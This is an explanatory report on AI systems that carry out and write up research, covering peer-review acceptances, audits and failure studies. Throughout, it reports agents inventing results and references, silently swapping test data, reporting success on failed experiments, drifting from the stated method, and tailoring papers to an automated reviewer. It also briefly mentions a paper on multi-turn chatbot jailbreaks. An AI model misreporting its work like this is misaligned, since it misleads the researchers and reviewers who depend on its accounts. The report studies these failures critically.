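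Agents still need a specialist to check the method when they choose a statistical estimate, decide which data to exclude, interpret an ambiguous image or pick the next experiment. The best time for this check is before the main analysis, when the agent can write down its plan, as in ReplicatorBench, including what result would count against the hypothesis and how it will handle problems in the data. A specialist can read this plan in a few minutes, and the LabBench hints suggest that one sentence of correction is sometimes enough. The specialist should then check that the agent followed the plan, because the agents in GeneBench-Pro often identified a problem and ignored it.

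## Can a system write a research paper that reviewers accept?

No single automatic score can show how good a whole research paper is. Some developers of end-to-end research systems have therefore turned to peer review, in which other researchers read a paper and advise a conference or journal whether to accept it. Since 2025, reviewers have accepted several papers that AI systems wrote wholly or mostly. The venues had very different standards, and people helped with most of the papers.

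### How The AI Scientist writes a paper

The best-documented system is Sakana AI's The AI Scientist. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes two versions. The earlier one starts from a template, a working program that a person supplies, and the later one needs only a broad topic.

| Step | Template-based version (2024) | Template-free version (2025) |
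|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Proposes variations on the experiment in the template | Writes proposals that resemble the abstracts of papers |
| Novelty check | Searches Semantic Scholar, an index of research papers, up to ten times and drops ideas too close to existing work | Searches the literature while drafting and revising each proposal |
| Code | The programming tool Aider edits the template | Claude Sonnet 4 writes new programs |
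| Experiments | Runs up to five in a fixed order, with up to four attempts to repair a crash | Explores many variants in parallel, using a tree search |
| Plots | Uses the template's plotting program | Writes plotting code, and a model that can read images checks the charts |
| Writing | Fills in a blank conference paper section by section | Drafts the paper directly, then revises it several times |

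Each node in the tree search is one version of the experiment, with its plan, program, results and charts. Suppose the system is testing whether darkened training photographs help a classifier at dusk. If the first program crashes, the system marks the node as buggy and may later add a node with an attempted fix. A node also counts as buggy if it has a misleading or unlabelled chart. If the program works, the system can add several nodes, each with the photographs darkened by a different amount. A language model compares the working nodes by their results, how training progressed and the quality of their charts, and the system expands the most promising ones.

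The search has four stages: getting a simple version to work, tuning its settings, running the main experiments, and removing components to find out which ones matter (*ablation*). Each stage after the first starts from the best node of the previous stage. Some nodes repeat an experiment from different random starting points so the paper can report an average and a spread. The whole process takes from several hours to more than 15 hours.

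Both versions end with a review by the system itself. A model writes five reviews using the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, then combines them into a decision to accept or reject.

### The workshop test

In 2025 the team submitted three papers from the template-free version to a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), with the organisers' consent. Workshops are smaller events within a conference and usually have lower standards. This one, called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", was about the limitations of deep learning and accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference.

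The workshop reviewed 43 papers. The reviewers knew that some came from an AI system, but not which ones. One of the three AI papers, which reported a negative result, received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance. According to Sakana AI, it scored higher than 55% of the human-written papers. The other two scored below the threshold. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted the first paper, but the team withdrew it, having decided in advance to withdraw all three whatever the outcome.

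People selected the three papers but did not edit them. The team picked the most promising outputs at every stage, and chose the final three after checking that the idea suited the workshop, the code implemented it correctly and the formatting was right. Yamada and colleagues point out that without this filtering the system would have written the same three papers, along with others and at a higher total cost. Even then, someone would have had to pick out the good ones.

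The workshop accepted about two-thirds of submissions, so one acceptance out of three is also below its average rate. The team's own researchers judged one of the papers good enough for a workshop and none good enough for the main conference.

In the *Nature* paper, Yamada and colleagues infer that later versions of the system will be substantially more capable, because its automated reviewer gave higher scores to papers from newer models and from larger tree searches. This is plausible, since the models used in 2025 are now several generations old. However, the reviewer is the team's own software, and it accepted about half of the 2025 ICLR papers in its test set that the conference had rejected.

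### An independent test of the template-based version

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, ran the template-based version with GPT-4o. They asked it for ways to reduce the energy used by recommender systems, which suggest films or products. They had to supply two example ideas and a template that took 15 hours to write. The system generated ten more ideas.

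The novelty check classed all 12 ideas as new. They included micro-batching, a well-known way of training a model on small groups of examples, and two of the researchers' own ideas, which they knew were not new. Beel and colleagues blame the check's method, which matches keywords and does little to analyze what earlier papers did.

Five of the 12 experiments never ran because the system could not fix its coding errors. Some that did run were meaningless. In one, the system was supposed to try four values of a setting but left it at 2 throughout and never reran the standard method for comparison. In another paper, the system called its algorithm more energy-efficient because training time had fallen from 116 seconds to 115, although memory use had risen.

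The system wrote papers on the seven experiments that ran. Four contained incorrect or invented numbers, and the median paper had only five references. Some were missing sections, and one of these had the placeholder "Conclusions Here". The system's own reviewer recommended rejecting all seven but did not flag the most serious errors.

Each paper cost about $6 in model fees and took three and a half hours of human work. Beel and colleagues compare the quality to that of work by an unmotivated undergraduate in a hurry, but they consider the system a significant advance because it produced complete papers so cheaply. Their test covered one topic, one dataset and one template, and an undergraduate with basic knowledge of machine learning ran it.

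These findings are compatible with the workshop result, because a system can occasionally produce an acceptable paper while most of its papers are poor. The accepted paper came from a later version with better models, and people had chosen it from a larger set. Yamada and colleagues also list many of the same faults, including undeveloped ideas, incorrect implementations and inaccurate citations.

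### Zochi and Agents4Science

Intology's system Zochi passed a stricter test when the main 2025 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) accepted its paper "Tempest". The paper presents an automated way of persuading chatbots to break their safety rules over several turns of conversation. The main conference accepted about one in five submissions, or 1,700 of more than 8,300 (ACL, 2025).

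*Zochi* had human help, though accounts differ on how much. According to Intology's announcement, *Zochi Achieves Main Conference Acceptance at ACL 2025*, humans only helped prepare the manuscript, typically with figures, citation formatting and minor fixes. Kirgis and colleagues also list internal review and the rebuttal, in which authors answer the reviewers' criticisms. A good rebuttal can decide whether a borderline paper is accepted. The topic also suits an agent, because software can quickly test whether an attack works. Even so, the ACL acceptance is stronger evidence of research ability than the workshop result.

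*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) is more informative about what happens before an acceptance because it describes the researchers' failures. They used six agents running Gemini 2.5 Pro to plan the research, and Claude Code to run the experiments and write the paper. The agents generated ideas from more than 135 published papers. After automated ranking and advice from people who wrote the source papers, Trehan and Chopra chose four ideas.

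Three of the four attempts failed. One was meant to combine two existing methods for planning with a *world model*, a program that learns to predict how its environment will change. Training hit a time limit with 1% of the steps complete. Claude Code then switched to a simpler and more familiar method, so the experiment no longer tested the original idea. Trehan and Chopra call this "implementation drift", and it contributed to all three failures. The agents also tended to report success when an experiment had plainly failed.

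The fourth attempt became a paper on why one method of detecting attacks on chatbots does not work. Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required an AI system as first author, accepted it. Three AI reviewers gave it 4, 6 and 4 out of 6, and a human expert gave it 4. Like The AI Scientist's successful paper, it reported a negative result, so an idea that fails can still lead to a publishable paper.

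Trehan and Chopra classified the writing as at least 95% AI, but they also describe two rounds of editing with Claude Code, partly to tone down the paper's claims. Such percentages therefore show only roughly how much people contributed.

Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* that the conference received 253 complete submissions. Three AI reviewers scored each one, a human expert read the 79 with the highest scores, and the organisers accepted 48.

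Authors described 23.3% of the submissions as at least 95% AI at every stage, but only 14.9% of the accepted papers. That implies an acceptance rate of roughly 12% for these papers and 21% for the rest. Only about seven of them were accepted, so the difference could partly be chance. The broader group of papers with a majority AI contribution at every stage did about as well as the others. Software that searched the web for every reference found nothing suspicious in only 44% of submissions.

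### The Agentic Scientist

The Agentic Scientist has a safeguard against the kind of drift that Trehan and Chopra saw. In each research cycle, one agent writes a hypothesis, a plan and a rubric before any experiment runs. A second agent carries out the plan and has to show that its work meets the rubric. However, the system separately selects which program to build on next, using correctness and the score, so later work can build on a program that doesn't meet the whole rubric.

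Lange and colleagues used a development version to help write one paper for ALIFE 2026, an artificial life conference. The paper was about error diffusion, a way of training neural networks that is closer to biology than backpropagation, the usual method. People chose the topic, the benchmarks and the initial rubric, which banned disguised forms of backpropagation. Within those limits, the system extended error diffusion from two categories to many and reached 96.7% accuracy on a standard set of handwritten digits.

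The researchers then checked the code, figures and references. They added text equal to 17.5% of the draft's length and deleted 10.7%. They changed a claim that the new method "significantly exceeds" a standard one on a set of control tasks to say that it "performs on par with" the standard method. They removed citations that did not support the text and added important missing ones, including the original work on error diffusion. Reviewers recommended a strong accept, a weak reject and a weak accept, and the conference selected the paper for a talk.

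Lange and colleagues say that people produced this paper with the system as a tool. The paper is good evidence that the system can help researchers, but much weaker evidence about what it can do alone, because a reviewer might well have rejected a draft that overstated its main comparison and left out the founding work. In 70 further campaigns, the system wrote papers without people correcting such problems, but only an automated reviewer scored them.

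### ScientistTwo

The largest set of results comes from Google Cloud's *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), which started from 107 problems from papers accepted at leading machine-learning conferences. For each problem, the system looked for limitations in the published method, proposed improvements, and tested them on part of the benchmark before running the full benchmark. It then carried out ablations, wrote a paper, and ran extra experiments in response to an automated reviewer.

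ScientistTwo beat the published result on 86 of the 107 problems. The average improvement was 25.2%, but the median was 7.7%, so a few large gains account for much of the average. The system picked its best idea by comparing results on the full benchmark, so some of the smaller gains may be luck. Still, improving on this many recent papers is an impressive engineering result, and well beyond anything Beel and colleagues saw in early 2025.

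The evidence about the papers themselves is weaker, because only automated reviewers rated them. ScientistTwo used one of these reviewers, ScholarPeer, while writing, and revised each paper to raise its ScholarPeer score. The other, Stanford Agentic Reviewer, played no part in the system's development. The table shows the share of papers each reviewer would accept. ICML is the International Conference on Machine Learning, and spotlights are papers it singled out.

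| Papers | Number rated | ScholarPeer | Stanford Agentic Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| By people, accepted at NeurIPS 2025 | 38 | 65.8% | 76.3% |
| By ScientistTwo, on the same problems | 33 | 87.9% | 75.8% |
| By people, ICML 2026 spotlights | 64 | 79.7% | 96.9% |
| By ScientistTwo, on the same problems | 49 | 93.9% | 69.4% |
| By ScientistTwo, all problems | 86 | 91.9% | 72.1% |

ScholarPeer rated ScientistTwo's papers above the human ones. The independent reviewer rated them about level with the NeurIPS papers and clearly below the ICML spotlights. On the ICML problems, a first round of revision raised the acceptance rate from 46.9% to 79.6% with ScholarPeer and from 49.0% to 73.5% with the independent reviewer, so the changes probably improved the papers. A second round raised the rate to 93.9% with ScholarPeer but lowered it to 69.4% with the independent reviewer, so by then the system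 was probably tailoring the papers to ScholarPeer.

The percentages also leave out the 21 problems on which ScientistTwo failed. If those problems are included, the independent reviewer would accept a paper on 58% of the total.

### What an acceptance proves

Human peer review is also unreliable, and NeurIPS has measured this twice. In 2014, two committees independently reviewed the same 166 papers and disagreed on 25.9% of them. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) notes that they agreed on only about half of the papers they accepted. Committees choosing at random would have agreed on about 23.5% of accepted papers.

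Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment on 882 papers in 2021. The two committees disagreed on 23.0% of them, compared with 35.1% expected by chance. Disagreement falls to 16.0% if near misses count as agreement. The other committee rejected about half of the papers that one committee accepted, and a paper that one committee rejected had a 14.9% chance of being accepted by the other.

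This gives a developer an easy way to get a paper accepted, which is to submit many. If each paper has a chance *p* and the decisions are independent, then for *n* papers:

chance of at least one acceptance = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each of three papers has a 14.9% chance of acceptance, the chance that all three are rejected is 0.851 × 0.851 × 0.851, or about 62%, so the chance of at least one acceptance is about 38%. The other two columns in the table use assumed chances, one for very weak papers at a strict conference and the other for weak papers at a lenient workshop.

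| Papers submitted | 5% chance each | 14.9% chance each | 40% chance each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 15% | 40% |
| 3 | 14% | 38% | 78% |
| 5 | 23% | 55% | 92% |
| 10 | 40% | 80% | 99% |
| 20 | 64% | 96% | More than 99.9% |

If a system submitted ten papers that each deserved rejection, there would therefore be a good chance that at least one would be accepted and could be announced as a success. The real chance may be lower, because papers from one system tend to share the same faults, and reviewers who reject one will often reject the others. It may also be lower because the 14.9% figure comes from human papers, some of which only just missed acceptance.

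Kirgis and colleagues make the same objection to peer review as a test of these systems, because a developer can report the acceptances and omit the failures. The AI Scientist's team reported all three papers it submitted and stated that it had tried no other venue. But it had filtered the system's outputs before submitting, so the result does not show how often the system writes a paper that reviewers would accept.

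*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) reports five consecutive runs of a system based on Codex. All five produced a finished paper, and AI reviewers judged the papers to be at or near workshop level. Fujimura disclosed deciding to include the first run after seeing the results of three later ones. No human reviewers assessed the papers, but because the report covers every run, readers can estimate a success rate, which they could not do from a single acceptance.

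Reviewers also check less than outsiders may assume. Kirgis and colleagues note that NeurIPS asks reviewers to examine a paper's main arguments but not to verify every line. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found about 300 papers with invented references at computational linguistics conferences, including more than 100 accepted at EMNLP 2025. If reviewers miss references that do not exist, they are unlikely to notice that a program did something different from what the paper describes, because that requires auditing the code.

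An acceptance shows that a few researchers found a paper relevant, readable and plausible. That is an achievement for a program, and most of the papers in Beel and colleagues' test would not have met that standard. To judge how reliable a system is, a reader also needs to know how many papers it wrote, how people chose among them, how many they submitted, and what they changed.

### How arXiv and conferences are responding

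Researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science usually post their papers on arXiv, a free server, before peer review. Volunteer moderators check submissions but do not review them in depth. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, almost twice as many as in September 2024, and that these generated nearly 9,000 support requests. Boboris attributes the increase partly to AI tools, but the total does not show how many of the papers an AI system wrote.

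The server has tightened its rules three times. In late 2025 it stopped accepting computer science review articles and position papers that had not passed peer review, because many seemed to be machine-written. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Antoniak, 2026) found that machine-written text was more common in review articles than in other papers. But there are far more papers of other kinds, and they included almost six times as many machine-written ones as the review articles did. The rule therefore misses most machine-written papers, and the field of computers and society could lose half its papers because of it.

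In May 2026, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit a paper with clear evidence that they did not check a model's output. After the ban, they must get each paper accepted at a reputable peer-reviewed venue before posting it, according to FlowingData (2026). Such evidence includes invented references and stray comments from the model, such as an offer to make changes. arXiv's scientific director told CERN Courier (2026) that the evidence must be "incontrovertible". Authors may still use AI, but the rule penalizes careless use. It would not catch poor science from a system that checks its references and removes such comments.

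Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has also limited how much anyone can submit. According to Avasthi (2026), each person can submit two papers a month and have three under consideration at once, with rejected papers counting towards the total. Avasthi objects that moderators' time now determines how much science enters the record, and that researchers who use AI well can produce good work faster than the limit allows. The criticism is fair, and Boboris describes the policy as a stopgap. The limit makes it harder to flood the server with automated papers, but it applies equally to good and bad ones.

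A more selective rule is hard to design because AI-text detectors measure only wording, which doesn't show who did the research. In *MELD* (2026), a text from NeurIPS 2025 looked more AI-like than one from 2022 in 88% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no change. A researcher who did all the experiments and asked a chatbot to polish the English could get a high score. The share of papers the detector flagged in arXiv's artificial intelligence category fell from 47% in January 2026 to 30% in June. Authors may have used AI less, or text from newer models may be harder to detect.

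*Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (2026) warns that automated papers could swell the pool of submissions. A conference that still accepted its usual percentage would then accept more papers. Suppose it normally accepts 2,500 of 10,000. If 4,000 worthless automated papers arrive and it still accepts 25%, it will accept 3,500, including up to 1,000 of the original papers that it would otherwise have rejected. A conference can avoid this by setting a standard instead of a percentage, but its reviewers would still have 4,000 more papers to read.

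## Do the finished papers match what the systems actually did?

Reviewers usually see only an author's account of the research. Suppose the agent in the bird study finds that the full test takes too long, so it tries the classifier on 200 of the clearer photographs and gets 91% right. If the paper gives this figure without mentioning the smaller test, a reader can't notice the problem. Human authors can do this too, but the risk is greater with automated systems because a language model writes equally fluently about good and bad experiments, and in some systems the agent that writes the paper is never given the code it describes.

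### Four faults that a paper can hide

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for four such faults:

- *Inappropriate benchmark selection*: testing a method on easy datasets, which makes it look better than it is.
- *Data leakage*: letting information about the test answers reach the method.
- *Metric misuse*: reporting whichever measure flatters the method instead of the one that fits the question.
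- *Post-hoc selection bias*: trying many versions and reporting only the one with the best test score.

One study tested Agent Laboratory, an open-source research system, and the template-free version of The AI Scientist. The researchers invented a new task so that it would not be in either system's training data. The system has to work out a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting sequences of coloured shapes. For example, the rule might be "exactly three triangles, and the fourth shape is red".

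To test how the systems choose benchmarks, the researchers made 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, gave them random names and asked each system to choose four. When the list included the best existing score on each dataset, 47% of The AI Scientist's selections came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when the scores were left out. However, only about a third of its proposals named any datasets. Agent Laboratory showed no preference for easy datasets. In 82% of the runs where it made a choice, it took the first four on the list.

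To test for leakage, Luo and colleagues reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels. A method that had learned the rule perfectly would then match only about 80% or 70% of them, so a much higher score would suggest that the system had looked at the test labels. Neither system had, but The AI Scientist still reported 100% in three of its 20 runs and 97% in a fourth. It had replaced the test data with a small sample or with data it had made up, and its papers did not always disclose this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs and did not disclose it in either paper.

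To test for metric misuse, the researchers let the systems choose between two equally reasonable measures of accuracy and corrupted the data so that one looked worse. Neither system consistently picked the more flattering measure. Agent Laboratory's choice depended mostly on the order in which the instructions listed the measures. When the shape-based measure came first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, even though it was the less flattering one in half of them. The AI Scientist reported other measures instead of these two in 16 of 40 runs.

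### Reporting the best of many results

An agent can engage in post-hoc selection even if every number in its paper is real. Suppose it tries 20 versions of the bird classifier, each of which would correctly identify 70% of all dusk photographs. It tests each version on 1,000 photographs. The scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points.

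If the versions make their mistakes independently, the best of 20 will score about 1.87 standard deviations above the average, or 72.7%. A paper that reports only this version will claim a false gain of 2.7 points. With 100 test photographs instead of 1,000, the best score would be about 78%. The usual safeguard is to choose a version using one set of photographs, called the validation set, and then test only that version on another set, where it would score about 70%.

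To check whether the systems take this precaution, Luo and colleagues collected 20 research projects, each with five candidate experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the best validation score had the worst test score. They then had each system's selection step choose again. The table shows how often each system picked the top and bottom candidates in 200 trials.

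| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed | The AI Scientist, original scores | The AI Scientist, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Reversing the test scores should have made no difference, but it changed both systems' choices, especially The AI Scientist's. The reversed scores are unrealistic, since a method that does worst on validation data will rarely do best on test data. The experiment therefore shows that test scores can influence both systems' choices, but not how much this inflates the scores in real papers.

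### What logs and code reveal

Luo and colleagues also tested how easily a reviewer could detect these faults. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it, and asked the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to identify which ones did. The table shows how often the model was right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

| Fault | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
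| Inappropriate benchmark selection | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Post-hoc selection bias | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Given only the paper, the model did about as well as chance at detecting faults. Given the logs and code too, it caught 78% of the faults but also wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. If 100 papers out of 1,000 had a particular fault, it would flag about 78 of those and 270 of the others. Its flags are useful for deciding which papers a person should examine, but not for rejecting papers.

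A human expert might notice more from the paper alone. The researchers also planted some faults by hand, including data leakage, and edited the logs to match, so these may have been easier to find than natural ones. Still, the improvement was large for every fault, which supports their recommendation that journals and conferences require complete logs and code with any AI-written paper.

### Common failures in 800 research runs

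Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, looked for a much wider range of problems. Their benchmark, AutoResearchEval, appeared in August 2026 and has 100 tasks from published papers in seven scientific fields. In the 70 open-ended tasks, the agent is told what researchers already believed and what remained unexplained, but not the paper's methods or conclusions. The other 30 tasks have a score to improve. Eight combinations of a model and a harness attempted every task, producing 800 trajectories.

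Experts read complete trajectories and sorted the problems they found into 45 patterns. An agent running Claude Opus 5 then looked for the patterns in all 800, using the code, data and logs as well as the final report. Its labels agreed fairly well with the experts' on a sample of 50. These were the most common patterns, along with three others that concern false or untraceable claims:

| Pattern | Share of runs |
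|---|---|
| The agent notices a serious flaw in its work but doesn't correct it | 82.5% |
| The report exaggerates the findings or leaves out negative results | 78.1% |
| The conclusion does not follow from the experiment | 77.5% |
| The code does something different from the method described | 72.1% |
| The test is circular, for example because the agent wrote the answer into its own simulated data | 69.0% |
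| The measure does not fit the research question | 68.1% |
| Claims in the report don't trace back to the code or logs | 60.5% |
| The report describes invented sources or steps | 39.0% |
| The agent invents results during the analysis | 15.6% |

In one run, GPT-5 mini studied how much energy a small neural network would save if half of its connections were removed. Its report gave the energy use as about 596 picojoules, but the data file gave 1,191.4, the same as for the full network. The agent had halved the figure while writing the report, assuming that half the connections would use half the energy.

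In another run, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote that it had checked its reading of two historical texts against a catalogue of 44 passages, but no such catalogue existed. A simpler model judge, which did not compare the report with the code, gave the run full marks.

A third agent reported that a simple model forecast a building's heating and cooling needs with 22.4% less error than a neural network. But the neural network had barely learned anything, so the comparison meant very little. The agent acknowledged this in a mock peer review at the end of its report, where it called the finding "uninterpretable", but it left the 22.4% figure in the opening of the abstract.

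Software problems such as crashes and missing files made up only 7.9% of the 12,712 failures the judge recorded. Most were failures in reasoning and reporting, and a reader of the finished paper would find these much harder to spot than a crash.

The percentages are probably too high, though. The judge had instructions to find 25 to 40 problems in a normal run, and a program rejected most analyses that listed fewer than 28. After a rejection, the judge had to find at least five more. Such quotas tend to make a judge count minor problems. The figures are better evidence of which failures are common than of how many reports are worthless.

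The most common pattern, in which agents named a flaw but did not fix it, also partly reflects the task. The published instructions told agents to finish with a peer review naming the weakest point in their argument, and to draw a cautious conclusion if the evidence was weak. They did not tell agents to go back and fix the weakness.

### Is the model or the harness at fault?

Fei and colleagues conclude that the underlying problem lies in the models rather than in any particular harness, because the same patterns appeared in all eight combinations. They say the models lack a "metacognitive loop", meaning that they don't reliably check their work, revise it and question their approach.

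The experiment can't show whether a failure comes from the model, the harness or the instructions. Six of the eight combinations of model and harness used Claude Code. Codex ran only GPT-5 mini, and Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, ran only Gemini 3.5 Flash. No model ran in two harnesses, so whenever the harness changed, the model changed too. Gemini 3.5 Flash left known flaws uncorrected in 60 of its 100 runs, compared with 82 to 92 for the models in Claude Code, and either the model or the harness could account for the difference. A failure that all eight combinations share could also come from the instructions, which were much the same in each.

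The six models run in Claude Code can be compared fairly. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 each invented results in 3 of 100 runs, while Qwen3.7 Max did so in 36. This is good evidence that the choice of model affects how often an agent makes up data.

Measuring the effect of the harness requires keeping the model the same. Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) did this in *ScientistOne*, which tested their own research system at Google Cloud. They ran five systems with Gemini 3.1 Pro on five computing problems, such as finding the cheapest way to send data between cloud providers. Each system wrote 15 papers. In the audit, software reran each submitted program to see whether it reproduced the paper's score, and looked up every reference in scholarly databases. Language models compared the method section with the code and checked whether the code broke the rules of the task.

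| System | Papers whose score was reproduced | Invented references | Papers whose method matched the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist (template-free) | 5 of 12 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

(The score check leaves out one problem because its score depends on the speed of the computer.)

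The systems differed greatly even though they all used the same model, and many of the failures had an obvious cause in the harness. DeepScientist and AI-Researcher let the model write references from memory. AutoResearchClaw's writing agent couldn't see the logic of the program it described, so it made up names and methods for the algorithms. The AI Scientist gave its writer summaries of every stage of the search, and the writer sometimes picked the best number from the wrong experiment. In one paper, it reported 25.39 for a program that scored 22.79.

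The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older systems because Meng and colleagues had to adapt them to the problems. The AI Scientist, which is designed to train machine-learning models, needed the most changes. Meng and colleagues advise against comparing it with the others on whether the method matches the code. Even excluding The AI Scientist, the results show that the harness strongly affects whether a paper matches the work behind it.

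Fei and colleagues' own argument partly supports this. They note that agents usually have the evidence against a false claim in their files, and that a harness could block a report until the agent has dealt with a flaw it wrote down. A harness can do less about an agent that never thinks of a second hypothesis, because the files contain nothing to compare. The model may well matter more for that kind of failure.

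### Linking claims to evidence

ScientistOne is designed to prevent these mismatches while it writes. It reads up to 100 full papers on a topic and records where it found each one. After the experiments, a writing agent prepares an outline and tags every factual claim with a pointer to its evidence, such as a log line, a score file or a reference. Ordinary code checks that the evidence exists and that the main score is correct. A critic agent looks for exaggeration and missing comparisons, and another agent rewrites or removes the claims that fail.

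The system then turns the outline into a paper and checks the claims again, because rewording can introduce errors. Of the 639 numerical claims in its 15 papers, 627 matched the log lines their tags pointed to. Most of the other 12 were false alarms, such as the memory size of a graphics processor.

One paper described its program as a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" that used a language model to guide its search, but the program was a fixed set of routing rules that never called a language model. A paper can pass every check and still be weak research. An automated reviewer would have accepted only six of ScientistOne's 15 papers, more than for any other system. Across all five systems, one of its most frequent criticisms was that papers did not compare their method with published ones.

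ScientistTwo, the later Google Cloud system that improved on many published results, has separate agents for repairing its papers. Nam and colleagues measured their effect with the same kind of audit:

| Check | Without repair agents | With repair agents |
|---|---|---|
| Papers whose scores were reproduced | 50 of 50 | 49 of 49 |
| Programs that broke the task's rules | 1 of 50 | 0 of 49 |
| Invented references | 19 of 1,840 | 0 of 1,814 |
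| Papers whose method matched the code | 39 of 50 | 49 of 49 |

The scores needed no correction because the coding agent was told from the start to write programs that anyone could run again. A model with web search finds invented references, and the writing agent corrects them. A coding agent also compares the draft's description of the method with the program and lists the differences, and the writing agent then changes the description to match the program.

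These substantial improvements show that extra checking can remove faults without a new model. But the repair agents target the same faults that the audit looks for, so a perfect result is weak evidence about other faults. The method repair also changes the paper rather than the study. If the code has drifted from the original idea, as it did in Trehan and Chopra's experiments, the corrected paper will describe the code accurately, but the idea will remain untested.

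Rerunning the code does not detect post-hoc selection either. In the bird example, the lucky version would score 72.7% every time on the same 1,000 photographs and pass the audit. An auditor would need new photographs or a log of all 20 attempts to detect the selection.

### Diagnosing failed experiments

Some misleading papers arise because the agent misunderstood a failed experiment. Many systems respond to a failure by having the model reflect on the logs once and propose a fix. Ma, Chu and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Reflection Is Not Enough* that this often leads the agent to adjust whatever is easiest to change, even when the problem is the experiment's design.

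Their system, SAGE, first repairs programs that produced no measurements. For other failures, a model proposes three to five explanations and cites evidence for each. A separate critic scores how serious each problem is and how well the evidence supports it. A fixed rule then selects the response, which may be to accept the result, improve the method, redesign the experiment or abandon the hypothesis.

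If darkened training photographs do nothing for the bird classifier at dusk, the photographs may be so dark that the birds are invisible, which is a fault in the method. Or the test set may contain hardly any dusk photographs, which is a fault in the design that adjusting the darkness wouldn't fix. SAGE evaluates both explanations before it changes anything. It also has a safeguard against discarding a hypothesis just because a valid experiment gave a weak result, so it can report negative findings.

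SAGE produced usable measurements for 11 of 12 topics across five fields, compared with 5 for a version that reflected once. In a blind evaluation of the complete output, SAGE scored 52.0 out of 100, the template-free AI Scientist 48.2 and the single-reflection version 24.8. The improvement over single reflection is large, although some of it may come from the step that repairs broken programs rather than the diagnosis. The lead over The AI Scientist is small for a test of 12 topics.

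SAGE also compares the numbers in a paper's tables with its recorded measurements and removes any it can't match. Ma and colleagues point out that this check does not cover the prose, so a paper could still misstate its method or name the wrong dataset.

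## Can an agent answer an open research question on its own?

A paper can describe its experiments accurately without answering its research question. Researchers who have just spent months on the same question are among the best judges of whether it does. In August 2026, Kirgis and colleagues ran what they call a *shadow evaluation*. They had an agent work on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, then asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The answers were not yet on the web, so the agent could not have learned them in training or looked them up.

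### The questions and the set-up

Language models tend to behave in stable ways, such as formally or cautiously, and researchers call these patterns personas. One question was whether a persona can be broken down into separate traits, each of which can be measured and controlled by changing the model's weights (its parameters). The agent had to invent a way to shift a trait, find out whether the traits were independent, and test whether shifting them affected a behaviour it had not trained for.

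The other question was about TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables of data. Suppose a hospital gives such a model the records of 2,000 past patients, including who was readmitted, and uses it to predict which current patients are at risk. If the current patients differ from the past ones, the predictions may get worse without anyone noticing, because nobody knows yet who will be readmitted. The agent had to design an alarm that sounds when accuracy has clearly fallen but stays silent when the patients have changed in a way that doesn't make the predictions worse. The alarm also had to use something particular to these models, so that the same idea would work less well, or not at all, on older kinds of model.

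Both runs used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, credit for renting graphics processors, its own virtual computer and access to the open web. It could also send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools and to a subagent that was given only the finished PDF and a NeurIPS review form. The original authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set the budgets. During the runs, people fixed a bug in the harness, extended the deadline from five days to six and asked for clearer writing.

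### What the original authors thought

David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute reviewed the personas paper, and Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto reviewed the TabPFN paper. Both rejected the agent's work.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |
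| Reviewer's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

In the personas study, the agent worked with five traits: formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical. Africa thought the agent had picked them by hand, for no clear reason. The agent also measured each trait mainly by counting words from a list. A model trained on cheerful text will use more cheerful words, so the count could exaggerate how far its personality had changed. According to the paper's own main result, changing the weights worked no better, at the same capacity, than an existing method that alters the model's internal signals while it runs.

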